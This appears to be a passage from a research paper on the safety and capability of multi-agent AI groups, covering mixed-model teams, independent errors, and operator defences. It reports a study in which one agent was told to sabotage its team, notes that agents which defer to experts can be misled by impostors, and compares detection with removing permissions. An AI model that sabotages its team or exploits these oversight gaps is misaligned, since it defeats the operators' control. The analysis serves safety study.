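The mixed groups have the fewest links and the smallest outbreaks, yet keep the full capability. This is ideal for an operator who wants useful work done safely, but it doesn't help a regulator worried that the task itself is dangerous. The regulator would prefer groups with only one kind of agent, even though they leave more links in place.

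Using different models creates a more direct conflict. Suppose two models each answer 60 percent of questions correctly. If they always fail on the same questions, both fail on 40 percent, and at least one is right on 60 percent. If their errors are independent, both fail on only 16 percent, and at least one is right on 84 percent. Because the two figures always add up to 100 percent, any reduction in joint failure equally increases the share of questions the pair could answer. This is purely a benefit for harmless work, but it also makes two different models more likely than two copies of one to succeed at a task such as designing a weapon.

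In practice, groups achieve only part of this potential. In a small trial on web research, Kim, Gu and colleagues found that centralised groups of mixed models scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than groups made up only of the stronger model, while decentralised mixed groups gained 2 points. Better coordination could later close the gap between actual and potential performance, so an evaluator should record both the ability a group has shown and the greater ability its members' skills would allow.

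A tendency to compromise can make a group both safer and less capable. When Pappu and colleagues instructed one member of some teams to sabotage the others, performance fell only slightly. They suggest that compromise limits a saboteur's influence in the same way it limits an expert's. If so, agents trained to defer to experts would become more capable together, but anyone who could pose as an expert would also find them easier to mislead.

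An operator therefore needs separate figures for danger and capability, because an improvement in one could hide a change in the other if they were combined in a single score. The operator also has a defence that doesn't depend on measuring capability well. Nagaraj and Lee model attackers and defenders whose abilities grow over time, and conclude that deleting the permission for a catastrophic action protects against that action at every level of ability, whereas detection has to keep pace with the attacker. In a network, the operator would have to delete the permission from every agent that the others can ask for help.
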